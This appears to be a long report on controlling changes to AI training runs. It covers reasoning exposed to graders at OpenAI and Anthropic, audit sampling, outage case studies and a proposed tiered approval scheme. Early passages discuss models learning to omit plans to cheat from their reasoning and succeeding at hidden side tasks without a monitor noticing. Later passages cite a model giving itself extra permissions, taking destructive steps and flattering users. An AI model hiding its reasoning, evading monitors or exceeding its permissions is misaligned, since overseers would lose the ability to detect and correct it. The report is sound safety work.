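Redwood Research mostly agrees, estimating that the evidence removes 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. The model might learn not to mention the desire, while the rest of its reasoning and the monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of such goals or of something similarly worrying. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

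The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, so this scenario involves 15 episodes in a million. Redwood gives 150 in a million, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. That figure fits another of its scenarios, in which seeing the reasoning changes 1% of the grader's scores. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out a 1% change, since graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway. If the whole training run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the first scenario would affect about 150 million tokens and the second about 1.5 billion.

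Redwood thinks the larger amount could exceed the training in almost any published experiment on how quickly grading damages a model's reasoning. The smaller amount makes the comparison less striking, but the problem remains because a model might need much less training to drop one rare kind of admission than to change its general style of reasoning. OpenAI's experiments did not test rare admissions.

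Even in Redwood's scenario, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But researchers would lose evidence about the model's goals, which they could otherwise have investigated before an attempt. Redwood also notes that its assessment depends on trusting OpenAI. The published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected it to support its conclusion.

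Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One could argue that it could not have, because the reasoning was irrelevant to the affected tasks. If a program checks whether a spreadsheet contains the correct total, nothing in the model's reasoning can change the result. On this view, the reward code had access to the reasoning but did not use it, so the model had no incentive to write it differently.

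This argument holds for programs that check only the result, but Anthropic says that the code sometimes included preference models, which judge how good an answer is. A preference model could easily give a lower score when the reasoning contains a plan to cheat, even if it mainly judges office work. Its instructions might also include general principles of good conduct. The share of episodes scored by a preference model therefore matters more than the 8% of episodes that had the error.

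Anthropic's tests provide only indirect evidence. Performance did not fall when Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, so the model was not relying on a hidden code in that reasoning. The result does not show whether the reasoning left anything out. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning, with or without this error.

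Google's result is consistent with OpenAI's. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts and applied directly to the text in which the model discussed them, so it put strong pressure on that text. OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning, but it seems to have had little influence on their scores. The danger depends mainly on how much the reasoning changes the reward, so an error that affects a low percentage of episodes can still be dangerous if the reasoning strongly changes the scores in them. On the evidence so far, OpenAI's error probably did little damage, while the effect of Anthropic's is harder to judge.

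Redwood warns against focusing too much on this one error. Training on final answers alone can also change how a model reasons, and models that learn from earlier models' outputs may copy their omissions. Redwood is more worried about whether laboratories can keep similar mistakes from affecting several models in a row. OpenAI found its error only when it built a tool to look for it. A laboratory without such a tool would have little basis for claiming it has never made the same mistake.

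### How far the comparison with outages holds

In both kinds of failure, good procedures missed the fault. Google Cloud released its faulty code region by region, but no policy triggered the code during the release. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small group of users but measured whether they liked the model, and people can like flattery. CrowdStrike's validator expected the same wrong number of inputs as the rules it checked. A laboratory that monitors a model's reasoning for cheating has a similar problem if its graders have trained the model not to mention cheating.

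Interactions between changes contributed to the Azure Front Door outage and, in OpenAI's view, to the sycophancy. In training, such interactions can cause problems without any bug, because each reward signal may work as its designers intended while their sum favours the wrong behaviour.

Late detection is common to both, but the delays are very different.

| Failure | First sign after release | Time from first sign to explanation |
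|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Failed requests | About ten minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Error pages | About two hours |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' feedback and internal monitoring | Less than a week, for an early assessment |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Complaints about overfamiliar language | Roughly four months |
| Graded reasoning at OpenAI | None reported before the scan | The scan identified the error directly |

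Mythos Preview provides another example of a check that ended too early. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use, and Anthropic confirms that it came to light in complex internal work and not in its evaluations. The model sometimes gave itself additional permissions or took destructive steps to get around an obstacle. Anthropic attributes this mainly to gaps in the range of training tasks and thinks errors in building those tasks may also have contributed.

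Like the Azure health checks, the review ended before the conditions that exposed the problem arose. Azure's servers crashed within minutes, though, so Microsoft could design a check that waits for processing to finish. A laboratory can't know how many days of realistic work it must watch before a rare behaviour appears.

The main difference from a configuration-caused outage is that nothing crashes. A server that can't read its configuration stops, and customers see an error page, but a model trained on a distorted reward keeps producing fluent answers, and its scores may improve. Cloudflare's old proxy also failed silently, but its failure was a single wrong value that appeared all at once. A reward changes a model through many small updates, so there may be no particular moment when the behaviour becomes a fault.

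This also makes the cause harder to establish. When Cloudflare restored an older file, most traffic recovered, which confirmed that engineers had found the problem. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o removed the sycophancy but could not show which of the combined changes had caused it. To find out, a laboratory has to repeat some of the training without the suspect change, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant. This takes much longer than restoring a file, so explanations of training errors often remain tentative.

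Training errors can also affect later models. GPT-5.5 picked up the habit of mentioning goblins from its fine-tuning data after OpenAI had retired the personality that first encouraged it. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from older ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore correct its graders and still pass on that habit by training new models on old transcripts.

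Azure's overwritten backup is a partial parallel, because a fault also entered the material that engineers relied on for the next start. A saved configuration is a specific set of data that engineers can inspect and repair, whereas a habit may be spread thinly over millions of training examples that each look acceptable alone.

In the example run, returning to the checkpoint at 12 trillion tokens might therefore not be enough if the problem is discovered after release, because the developer may already have used the model's answers to train a successor. It is uncertain whether a hazardous biological skill would pass to the successor as easily as a verbal habit, which can appear in answers on any subject. That would probably depend on whether the reused answers contained the relevant knowledge.

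### Few documented cases involve dangerous capabilities

All of these cases concern a model's behaviour or its developer's ability to monitor it. Sycophancy can harm users, and hidden reasoning can make other risks harder to detect, but neither is a capability such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. There appears to be no published case of a developer tracing an unexpected rise in such a capability to a small training change. The 2026 regressions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were declines in performance.

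The closest candidate for an effect of the grading error is an increase in Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on attempts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. The increase matters because this ability could help a model evade oversight. But the rate is still low, and Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise without the error.

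A strong capability can also go unmeasured. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist. There is no evidence that a late or accidental training change was responsible, so this is an example of a missing test rather than a failure in change control.

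The shortage of cases is weak evidence that such increases are rare. Users noticed the flattery and the goblins in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI found its grading error by searching for a specific engineering fault. Neither method would likely reveal that a model had become better at planning work with a pathogen. A developer that found such an increase might also have good reason not to publish the details. Anthropic withholds some passages of its risk report because it expects that publishing them would increase the risk of misuse.

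Looking for capabilities that rose "more than expected" requires someone to record an expectation first. Tests under frontier safety frameworks compare a model with a threshold, and a model can improve sharply and still remain below it. If the team in the example run predicted before the change that additional life-science text would raise a biology score from 40% to 43%, a result of 55% would prompt an investigation. Without the prediction, the team might record only that the model had passed.

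## Recording and checking what the run is actually doing

A predicted biology score of 43% is useful only if the team knows exactly which run the prediction is for. To know that, the team needs a list of everything that can change the model, which includes much more than a settings file. *No Second Run* describes a team that trained a 30-billion-parameter model in three months, using 1,053 data subsets, 106 hyperparameter fields and more than 130 versions of its infrastructure code.

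### What belongs in the record

| Input | What to record |
|---|---|
| Data | Share of each source, exact files with a fingerprint of each, filter versions, reading order |
| Generated files | Cached copies, converted text and indexes, with the version of the program that made them |
| Text conversion | Tokenizer, chat template, and which tokens count towards the loss |
| Hyperparameters | Each value and its planned schedule |
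| Randomness | Seeds, and how each machine derives its own seed |
| Software | Versions of the training code, libraries and drivers |
| Hardware | Number and type of machines, division of the model between them, order in which they add up results |
| Rewards | Grader model and version, its full prompt, every field it receives, weight of each signal |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, permissions and time limits |
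| Restart state | Optimizer state, position in the data, random-number state, schedule counters |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

Inputs that look too minor to record can still affect the run. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) warns in its course on pretraining that if a team joins its data sources end to end, instead of mixing them in every batch, the model forgets earlier material and the order becomes a hyperparameter. Even the order of addition matters, because computers round. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits but also perform far more additions.

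Once the list is complete, the team freezes one version as the baseline. It then logs each change from that baseline, with the old and new values, the step at which it took effect, its author, the reason and the approved request. Scripts have to log their changes too, since a program such as DeepSeek's loss-jump detector can alter a run by itself.

The log is more useful if all teams share it. In *No Second Run*, uneven use of the model's sub-networks appeared in the training metrics, but the cause was an infrastructure change that interacted with the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. No single team had all the evidence. The shared record also kept explanations already ruled out, so nobody would investigate them again weeks later.

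### Public training logs

An early public example is the logbook of OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The team planned to raise the learning rate over 2,000 steps and then lower it linearly, but they departed from this plan several times when the loss began to diverge. They also tightened a limit on the size of updates, tried another optimizer before returning to the original, and moved to a newer version of Megatron, their training library. The new version was faster, but it also changed the size of values inside the network, so a seemingly routine upgrade affected the training itself.

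Marin, an open laboratory, published a more detailed account of training a 32-billion-parameter model, listing the step at which it made each change. At step 18,500 the team cut the batch size from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 because it had lost one of its four groups of chips and needed a number divisible by three. It restored the batch size to 8,192 at step 21,010, when the run moved to other hardware. The move also required a small change to how the software saved memory, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Changing the batch size to suit the hardware can also affect what the model learns.

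Later entries record attempts to stop sudden jumps in loss. At step 72,233 Marin added a filter that limited unusually large updates, then accidentally switched it off between about steps 74,000 and 80,000. Marin thinks this may have contributed to the worse instability that followed.

### Declared and effective configuration

A run's declared configuration is the set of settings specified in its files and records, while its effective configuration is the set the machines actually use. A serious fault in the Marin run came from a difference between the two.

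Marin's mathematics data accidentally included some test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that developers use to test models. The team corrected the program that prepared the data, but the run used an earlier copy, stored on the cluster, that still contained the questions, so a reviewer who checked only the program would have found nothing wrong.

Marin found the problem in the last phase of training, which used 1.07 trillion tokens. With the usual prompt, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K. Training on test questions normally raises a score, but the copies in the training data used a different format, which Marin believes made the usual format harder for the model. The team discarded the phase and repeated it with different mathematics data and a better shuffle. The discarded phase added about a sixth to the 6.44 trillion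 tokens used to train the finished model. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, but the team could not tell how much of the gain came from the new data and how much from the shuffle.

The shuffle also had a fault. To save memory, Marin's program calculated each item's position with the formula (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*, where *N* is the number of items. This reaches every item exactly once if *a* and *N* have no common factor, but the order may be far from random. With a million items and *a* = 3, a batch of 8,192 would come from a stretch of about 24,600 neighbouring items, or 2.5% of the data. Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss moved to a new level, as if the data mix had changed, although every source still had its declared share. In the example run, life-science text could similarly make up 5% of every batch while most of the virology papers arrived in one short period.

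Comparing settings with a baseline catches some errors that the loss does not show. *ATTUNE* (2026), which covers a system that uses AI agents to tune training speed, reports that a tenfold increase in the learning rate changed the first-step loss by only 0.02%, while correct runs differed by up to 1.98%. The machines calculate this loss before the first update, so the learning rate has not yet had any effect. The system rejected the run as a configuration fault. But it missed a code fault that made the machines skip part of combining their gradients, the adjustments that each had calculated from its own share of the batch. That fault did not change the first-step loss at all.

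The training run for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, had a code fault that did not show in its settings file, which was correct. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), engineers split the model across pairs of GPUs, and the program gave both GPUs in each pair the same random seed, so the starting values in the two parts were correlated. The loss looked normal. After about one trillion of 11 trillion tokens, the team found that the model scored worse on tests than an older model had at the same stage, although the new one was nearly twice as large. The team restarted the run and lost about two days of work on 384 GPUs.

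The team had also split the 3-billion-parameter model across GPUs in earlier trials, so comparing those trials with one another could not reveal the fault. They found it by training a smaller model both with and without the split. Even an accurate record of the seed would not have helped unless someone also knew how each GPU used it.

Numerical tests can also miss errors in the data. Hugging Face's engineers chatted with a partly trained model and discovered that their processing code had deleted every system message, the standing instructions for how a model should behave.

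### Comparing the run with an outside reference

Hugging Face was fortunate to have saved checkpoints from an older model. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that requires an outside reference for every check, meaning one that the code under test did not produce. To check data, the system runs every row of its sample datasets through the training software and compares the resulting tokens with those from the model's official template and tokenizer. This could catch the deletion of system messages if the sample data contained any.

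Before loading a saved model, Plumbline fills every parameter with an invalid value, so any parameter the software fails to load is obvious. To test exporting, it trains for one step at a learning rate of zero and checks that the exported parameters match the originals exactly. For some checks, it also inserts a known fault to make sure the check can fail. If it cannot complete a comparison, it reports the result as inconclusive, never as a pass.

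Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. In 32 of the problems, training continued without an error message. The models were newly released and the frameworks had only recently begun to support them, so a mature pretraining system might have fewer faults. Still, the share of silent faults is a good reason not to rely on a falling loss as evidence that a run is working correctly.

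A more exact method is to compare two runs bit for bit. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fixes the seeds, data order, library routines and order of addition, then records fingerprints of the values passing through each part of the network. If two runs should perform the same calculation, the first mismatch shows where to look for the error. In one case at ByteDance, experts had spent five days trying to explain an alert that came after more than 3,000 steps, without success. Using OpGuard, engineers traced it in about 15 minutes to a routine that sometimes corrupted a few numbers. The fault had changed the loss by only about 0.00001 when the runs first diverged.

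A separate mode of OpGuard found 21 machines that silently produced wrong results after passing their manufacturers' health checks, so even a correct list of software and settings does not guarantee a correct calculation. But a mismatch between two runs' values is evidence of a fault only when the runs should be identical. If the team raises the share of life-science text in one of them, the values should differ.

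### Invariants and the rule about reasoning

An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout a run and that a program can check. For example, Marin's update filter had to stay on. A program that checked this at every step would have raised an alarm as soon as someone switched the filter off.

Software can learn some invariants from past runs. *torchtest2* (2026) describes TrainCheck, which finds conditions shared by known-good runs and checks new runs against them. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one iteration. But such a tool depends on the earlier runs being correct. Anthropic's accidental grading of reasoning affected several models, and a tool that learned from those runs could have treated the error as normal.

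People have to write down the rule that graders must not see the model's reasoning. To test whether a run follows it, an engineer calculates the reward for a finished attempt at a task, then changes the reasoning but keeps the task, actions and final answer the same, and calculates the reward again. If the reward changes by more than it does when the same attempt is scored twice, the reasoning is affecting it.

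The replacement should contain something a grader would react to, such as an explicit plan to cheat, because a harmless paraphrase might not change the score even if the grader could read it. To measure the effect, Redwood Research suggests taking the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without access to the reasoning, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward during training. For example, a difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives 5%.

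A grader that receives the reasoning may change its score only in response to rare admissions, so an unchanged score does not prove that the reasoning is hidden from it. A more direct test is to insert a random string into the reasoning and search for it in everything the graders receive. A laboratory can run this test automatically whenever someone changes the reward code or adds a training environment (a set of tasks with its own tools and scoring).

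A laboratory can scan finished runs automatically, as OpenAI did, only if it keeps the inputs its graders actually received or enough information to reconstruct them. It could not detect the error from the declared rule alone, because under that rule the graders could not see the reasoning. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's system may reliably prevent this particular error from recurring there.

### How many samples an audit needs

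When a laboratory has no automatic check, staff can inspect a random sample of training episodes. If a fraction *e* of all episodes contain an error, the chance that a sample of *n* episodes includes at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If 8% of episodes contain an error, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%.

| Episodes affected | Chance of at least one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
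|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

An error as common as Anthropic's should therefore be easy to find if the inspectors see exactly what the reward code received and know that reasoning should not be there. Even if they recognised only half of the faulty episodes, 100 samples would give them a 98% chance of catching at least one. Rare errors are much harder to find. Finding no errors in 100 samples rules out, with 95% confidence, only errors that affect more than about 3% of episodes. Inspecting 30,000 samples would take 500 hours at one minute per episode.

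Sampling by environment greatly reduces the work, because an error in one environment's code often affects all of its episodes. Suppose a run has 500 environments and the faulty one supplies only 0.01% of the episodes. If all of its episodes are faulty, sampling one episode from each environment is certain to include a faulty one, with 500 samples instead of 30,000. If only half are faulty, sampling five from each environment, or 2,500 in total, gives a 97% chance of including one.

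Errors can also cluster in time. An earlier grading error at Anthropic occurred mostly near the end of training. An error that affects 0.01% of all episodes but occurs only in the last 1% of the run affects 1% of the episodes in that period. Sampling about 300 of those episodes gives a 95% chance of finding it. Staff should also take new samples whenever an environment changes, because an earlier clean result applies only to the old version.

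### The record for the example run

For the change in life-science text, the record would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Raise life-science text from 2% to 5% for the last 8 trillion tokens; names of the requester and approver; reason: weak biology results |
| Baseline | Identifier of the configuration and fingerprint of the checkpoint at 12 trillion tokens |
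| Intended difference | New share of every source, including those that lose text |
| Additional text | Files and fingerprints, subjects, filter version, number of repeats, shuffle method and seed |
| Unchanged inputs | Learning-rate schedule, batch size, code and library versions, number of machines |
| Expected result | Biology score of 43%, with the date of the prediction |
| Effective result | Tokens counted by source and subject in the batches that the machines used |
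| Invariants | No test questions in the new text; shares add up to 100%; all data fingerprints match |

The token count is the entry most likely to reveal an error like Marin's. In the first 10 billion tokens after the change, the team should find 500 million, or 5%, from life science. If it finds 200 million, the machines are still using the old mix. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the program selects them independently, chance would usually move the measured share by only about 0.01 percentage points, so even a share of 4.9% would need an explanation.

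Counting tokens by subject is important because a small topic can go unnoticed in a large category. If 0.01% of the additional 240 billion tokens dealt with one hazardous technique, the model would train on 24 million more tokens about it. The record could show this only if someone had labeled the technique separately.

Even a perfect record of what the model received cannot show what it learned. It cannot show whether those 24 million tokens would push a hazardous skill past a threshold like those in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, or whether the model would combine them with something it had learned much earlier. Ai2 (2026), which develops the open Olmo models, warns that training can improve a model overall and still strengthen a behaviour that nobody thought to test for. It also describes how the company Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour.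 Detailed records make such an investigation easier once someone has noticed the behaviour.

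## Sorting changes by risk and deciding who approves them

The record for the example run lists an approver. In many organisations the approver is a change-advisory board, and two large sets of data show how such boards have performed.

### Evidence on advisory boards

For *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software teams. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body or a senior manager. DORA looked for a link between formal approval and fewer failed changes and found no evidence of one. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top-performing group.

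The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. DORA grouped teams by how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service and what share of their changes fail. A team that waits for a weekly board meeting will do badly on the first two measures even if the board prevents every failure. The result on failed changes is more relevant, but DORA's scale for them is coarse. Its best band runs from 0 to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 4% to 1% would leave its team in the same band.

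DORA also surveyed people only once, recruited them through mailing lists, social media and referrals, and analysed correlations. An organisation may set up an approval board because its systems are fragile, and that fragility could also explain its poor results. The data are consistent with approvals causing harm by leading teams to release larger, riskier batches less often. *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021) quotes a stronger claim from a 2018 book by DORA researchers, that outside approval is worse than no approval process at all. The same passage reports no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate, so the claim rests on slower delivery and recovery.

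DORA still recommends that a colleague on the same team review and approve each change, and that software block changes that exceed a set limit, for example by greatly increasing storage costs.

In 2021 the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published an analysis of more than a million technology changes that financial firms had made in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that the firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some boards had not rejected a single change. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, describes this as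 a tendency towards rubber-stamping.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that a review board fails to screen out bad changes. Suppose 4% of the major changes that reach a board would cause an incident. A board with perfect foresight would approve the other 96%, while a board that rejected 10% at random would look stricter but stop only about a tenth of the bad changes. Staff may also improve or withdraw weak requests before the meeting. It would be more useful to know how often the rejected changes would have failed, but nobody can observe that directly.

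The FCA suggested that boards may do more to coordinate changes than to check their safety. It also found fewer change-related incidents at firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old, and higher success rates at firms that made smaller, more frequent releases. These are also correlations, and good management may explain both the practices and the results. The low rate for emergency changes doesn't mean that skipping review is safe. The FCA thought staff might be more alert to risk in an emergency, and many emergency changes may be small repairs.

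Both studies count failures that somebody noticed. If a change to a training run made a model better at designing pathogens and caused no other trouble, a similar study would count it as a success.

### How Rogers and Optus misjudged the risk

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers lost its mobile, home and business services nationwide for about a day, affecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to the sixth phase of a seven-phase network upgrade. Staff who were cleaning up configuration files deleted a filter that limited how much routing information one group of routers sent to the central ones. The central routers had no limit on how much they accepted and began to fail within two minutes.

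Rogers had rated the first change in the upgrade as high risk and later ones as medium. Its rating algorithm lowered the risk rating to reflect earlier successes, so it rated the sixth phase as low risk. The low rating meant that the change did not need additional scrutiny, more senior approval or a laboratory test. Xona Partners found that the rating went against industry practice, which treats such a routing change as high risk.

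The earlier phases had changed other things, so their success was little evidence that deleting the filter was safe. Even if all five had made the same change, five successes would only rule out a failure rate above 45%, at 95% confidence.

Rogers had made several changes in the same overnight window, and its engineers struggled to decide which one to reverse. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. The company has since written a new rating algorithm, which would have classified the change that caused the outage as high risk. Its designers already knew about the outage, so this is the least the algorithm should do. Xona Partners says that only use will show how well it works.

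Many Optus customers in Australia could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency number, for almost 14 hours on 18 September 2025. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, only 150 connected. TelSoc, a telecommunications society, republished a detailed account of the independent review that Kerry Schott led for the Optus board.

Optus's contractor, Nokia, was upgrading 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had succeeded. For the sixteenth, an Optus engineer decided to have the firewall isolated first as a precaution, although none of the six earlier upgrades of this type had involved isolation. Isolating it was safe only if staff also diverted the traffic, and Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include the diversion. Ordinary calls took another route, but most emergency calls did not.

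The work bypassed a deeper engineering review because Nokia classified it as both urgent and "no impact". The equipment inventory listed the firewall as low risk, which kept the request away from senior members of the advisory board. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure, and none noticed the missing step. Their reviews were hardly independent, because they read the same document and probably shared the same assumptions. Three independent reviewers who each had a 30% chance of missing the step would all miss it only 2.7% of the time.

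Schott blamed a lack of care and discipline. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reports that the Optus chair similarly told a Senate committee that controls existed but staff had not followed them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by a software reliability specialist, objects that the engineer correctly carried out a procedure that colleagues had reviewed. It criticises Schott for not asking why the choice of procedure and the risk ratings made sense to staff at the time.

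The objection is fair for the procedure, but it does not excuse the ratings, which Schott considered unjustified. The objection is also more useful for designing a review, because telling three reviewers to be more careful would not have told them what to look for. More evidence may emerge in court, where the Australian regulator, ACMA (2026), alleges that Optus Mobile breached its emergency-call obligations 1,005 times.

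At both companies, a change's risk rating determined how much review it received, and there seems to have been no effective independent check on the rating. A laboratory that sorts its training changes by risk would have the same weakness if the team requesting a change could also choose its risk rating.

### Limits agreed in advance

A laboratory can approve some changes in advance so that it doesn't have to assess every change individually. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves through retraining. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can seek advance approval for planned changes by including a predetermined change control plan in its application.

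FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, and what results the new version must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

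Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, as long as the program still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set. If a retrained version detected only 88%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to make the program look for tumours, because that would be a new purpose.

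Operators of US nuclear plants work under a different rule, 10 CFR 50.59. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the accidents that could happen and how the plant would withstand them. The operator can change the plant without the regulator's prior approval unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets one of eight conditions. In practice, staff first screen out changes that could not harm a safety function described in the report. For the rest, they check in writing whether the change would:

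- make an accident, or a malfunction of important equipment, more than minimally likelier than the report assumed (two conditions);
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse (two conditions);
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result (two conditions);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material;
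- depart from the method of evaluation that the report used.

If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment. The words "more than minimal" date from 1999. The earlier rule covered any possible increase in probability or consequences, so a strict reader could have applied it to almost any change.

The last condition is especially relevant to AI. If a laboratory changes its biology test or how it prompts the model during the test, a stable score no longer shows that the capability is stable. Laboratories therefore need to control changes to the tests as well as changes to the model.

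Neither system transfers directly to AI training. A general-purpose model lacks the defined purpose that a medical device has. A nuclear operator can compare a change with calculated accident frequencies and radiation doses, but no AI developer can calculate how likely a given data mix is to produce a dangerous capability. A developer would have to define its limits by what goes into training and by test results. Both US systems also start from a design that a regulator has approved, whereas the scheme below is internal and separate from any legal triggers for reassessing a model.

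### A proposal with three levels

The scheme proposed below combines these rules with the lessons of the outages. No laboratory is known to have tested it in this form.

| Level | Typical changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed within tested limits | A learning rate inside a range already covered by branch runs; replacing a damaged data file with an identical copy | Software checks the limits and logs the change |
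| Independent review | A new optimizer, library version, batch size or grader | A qualified person outside the requesting team, after consulting the owners of systems that depend on the setting |
| Capability tests first | More text or tasks close to a dangerous capability; a change with a plausible serious effect that current tests would miss | The independent reviewer and the head of capability testing, once they have the results |

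The reviewer assigns the level by considering four properties of the change:

- **Reach.** How much of the remaining training does it affect, and could later models inherit the effect?
- **Reversibility.** By the time anyone noticed a fault, how much training would the team have to discard?
- **Measurability.** Is there a test that would reveal the harmful effect, and could it do so before the end of the run?
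- **Closeness to a hazardous subject.** Does the change add text, tasks, rewards or tools related to biological weapons, cyberattack or another dangerous capability?

The reviewer sets the risk level by the most worrying answer. Averaging the answers could let three reassuring ones cancel out a serious one, much as earlier successes lowered the risk rating at Rogers. A good record on other changes should not lower the level, although a test of this change may. If the reviewer is unsure, the change goes to the higher level.

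How easily a team can reverse a change depends on how soon it notices the problem, as well as on saved checkpoints. If a bad learning rate makes the loss jump within an hour, the team loses an hour of training. A distorted reward may have no visible effect until users try the finished model, and then the team may have to discard all the training done since the change.

A library upgrade meant only to speed up training still needs review because it can change values inside the network, as Meta's OPT team found. The reviewer also has to ask who else depends on the setting being changed. Asking this could have exposed the danger in Cloudflare's permissions change.

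Some requests fit none of the levels because they would break an invariant. For example, a team that wants graders to see the model's reasoning first has to argue for changing the rule against it. The head of capability testing should not be able to waive that rule for one run.

### Small changes that add up

A limit on each change is not enough. If the software allowed any increase of up to 10% in the life-science share without review, a team could raise the share from 2% to 2.2%, then to 2.42%, and so on. The tenth step would take it to about 5.2%, which is above the level in the example request.

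The nuclear rule has a similar difficulty. Industry guidance treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose as minimal if, among other things, it uses no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. Seven successive increases, each using a tenth of the margin that remains, would use just over half of the original margin.

The scheme therefore measures every change against the original plan, not against the last approved setting. In the example run, the limit could be a 10% increase in total life-science tokens, from 400 to 440 billion. The additional 40 billion tokens would allow the following shares for the rest of the run:

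| Point at which the share rises | Highest share under the 10% limit on total tokens |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | 2.2% |
| After 12 trillion tokens | 2.5% |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 4% |

The limit on tokens is not enough on its own, because a share of 4% would double the frequency of life-science text at the end of training, when developers often use their most carefully selected data. A second limit could keep the share below 2.5% at all times. Both limits are illustrative, and the team would need branch runs to justify them before training began.

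Different kinds of change can also cause a problem in combination, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o, and no limit on a single setting would catch that. After every ten changes within the limits, a reviewer could look at all ten together and decide whether the model needs another test. Applying changes at different checkpoints would also make the cause of a problem easier to find. Rogers had trouble finding the cause of its outage partly because it had made several changes in one night.

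### A route for emergencies

Some problems cannot wait for a reviewer. If the loss diverges at night or a group of machines fails, the engineer on duty should be able to pause the run or return to the last known good checkpoint and configuration without approval, because these actions restore something that others have already reviewed.

An engineer may occasionally need to apply a new setting instead. They first save a checkpoint and record the reason, then get an independent review within 24 hours. If the reviewer rejects the setting, the team returns to the saved checkpoint. At 0.1 trillion tokens a day, the 24-hour limit keeps the possible loss to half a percent of the example run.

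An emergency request has to state what the team would lose by waiting. Nokia classified the Optus upgrade as urgent even though preparation had begun six weeks earlier. Urgency may justify an earlier review, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is and should never lower its risk level. The emergency route should also exclude new data or tasks on hazardous subjects, since the run can continue on the old mix while the team waits.

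### Classifying the example change

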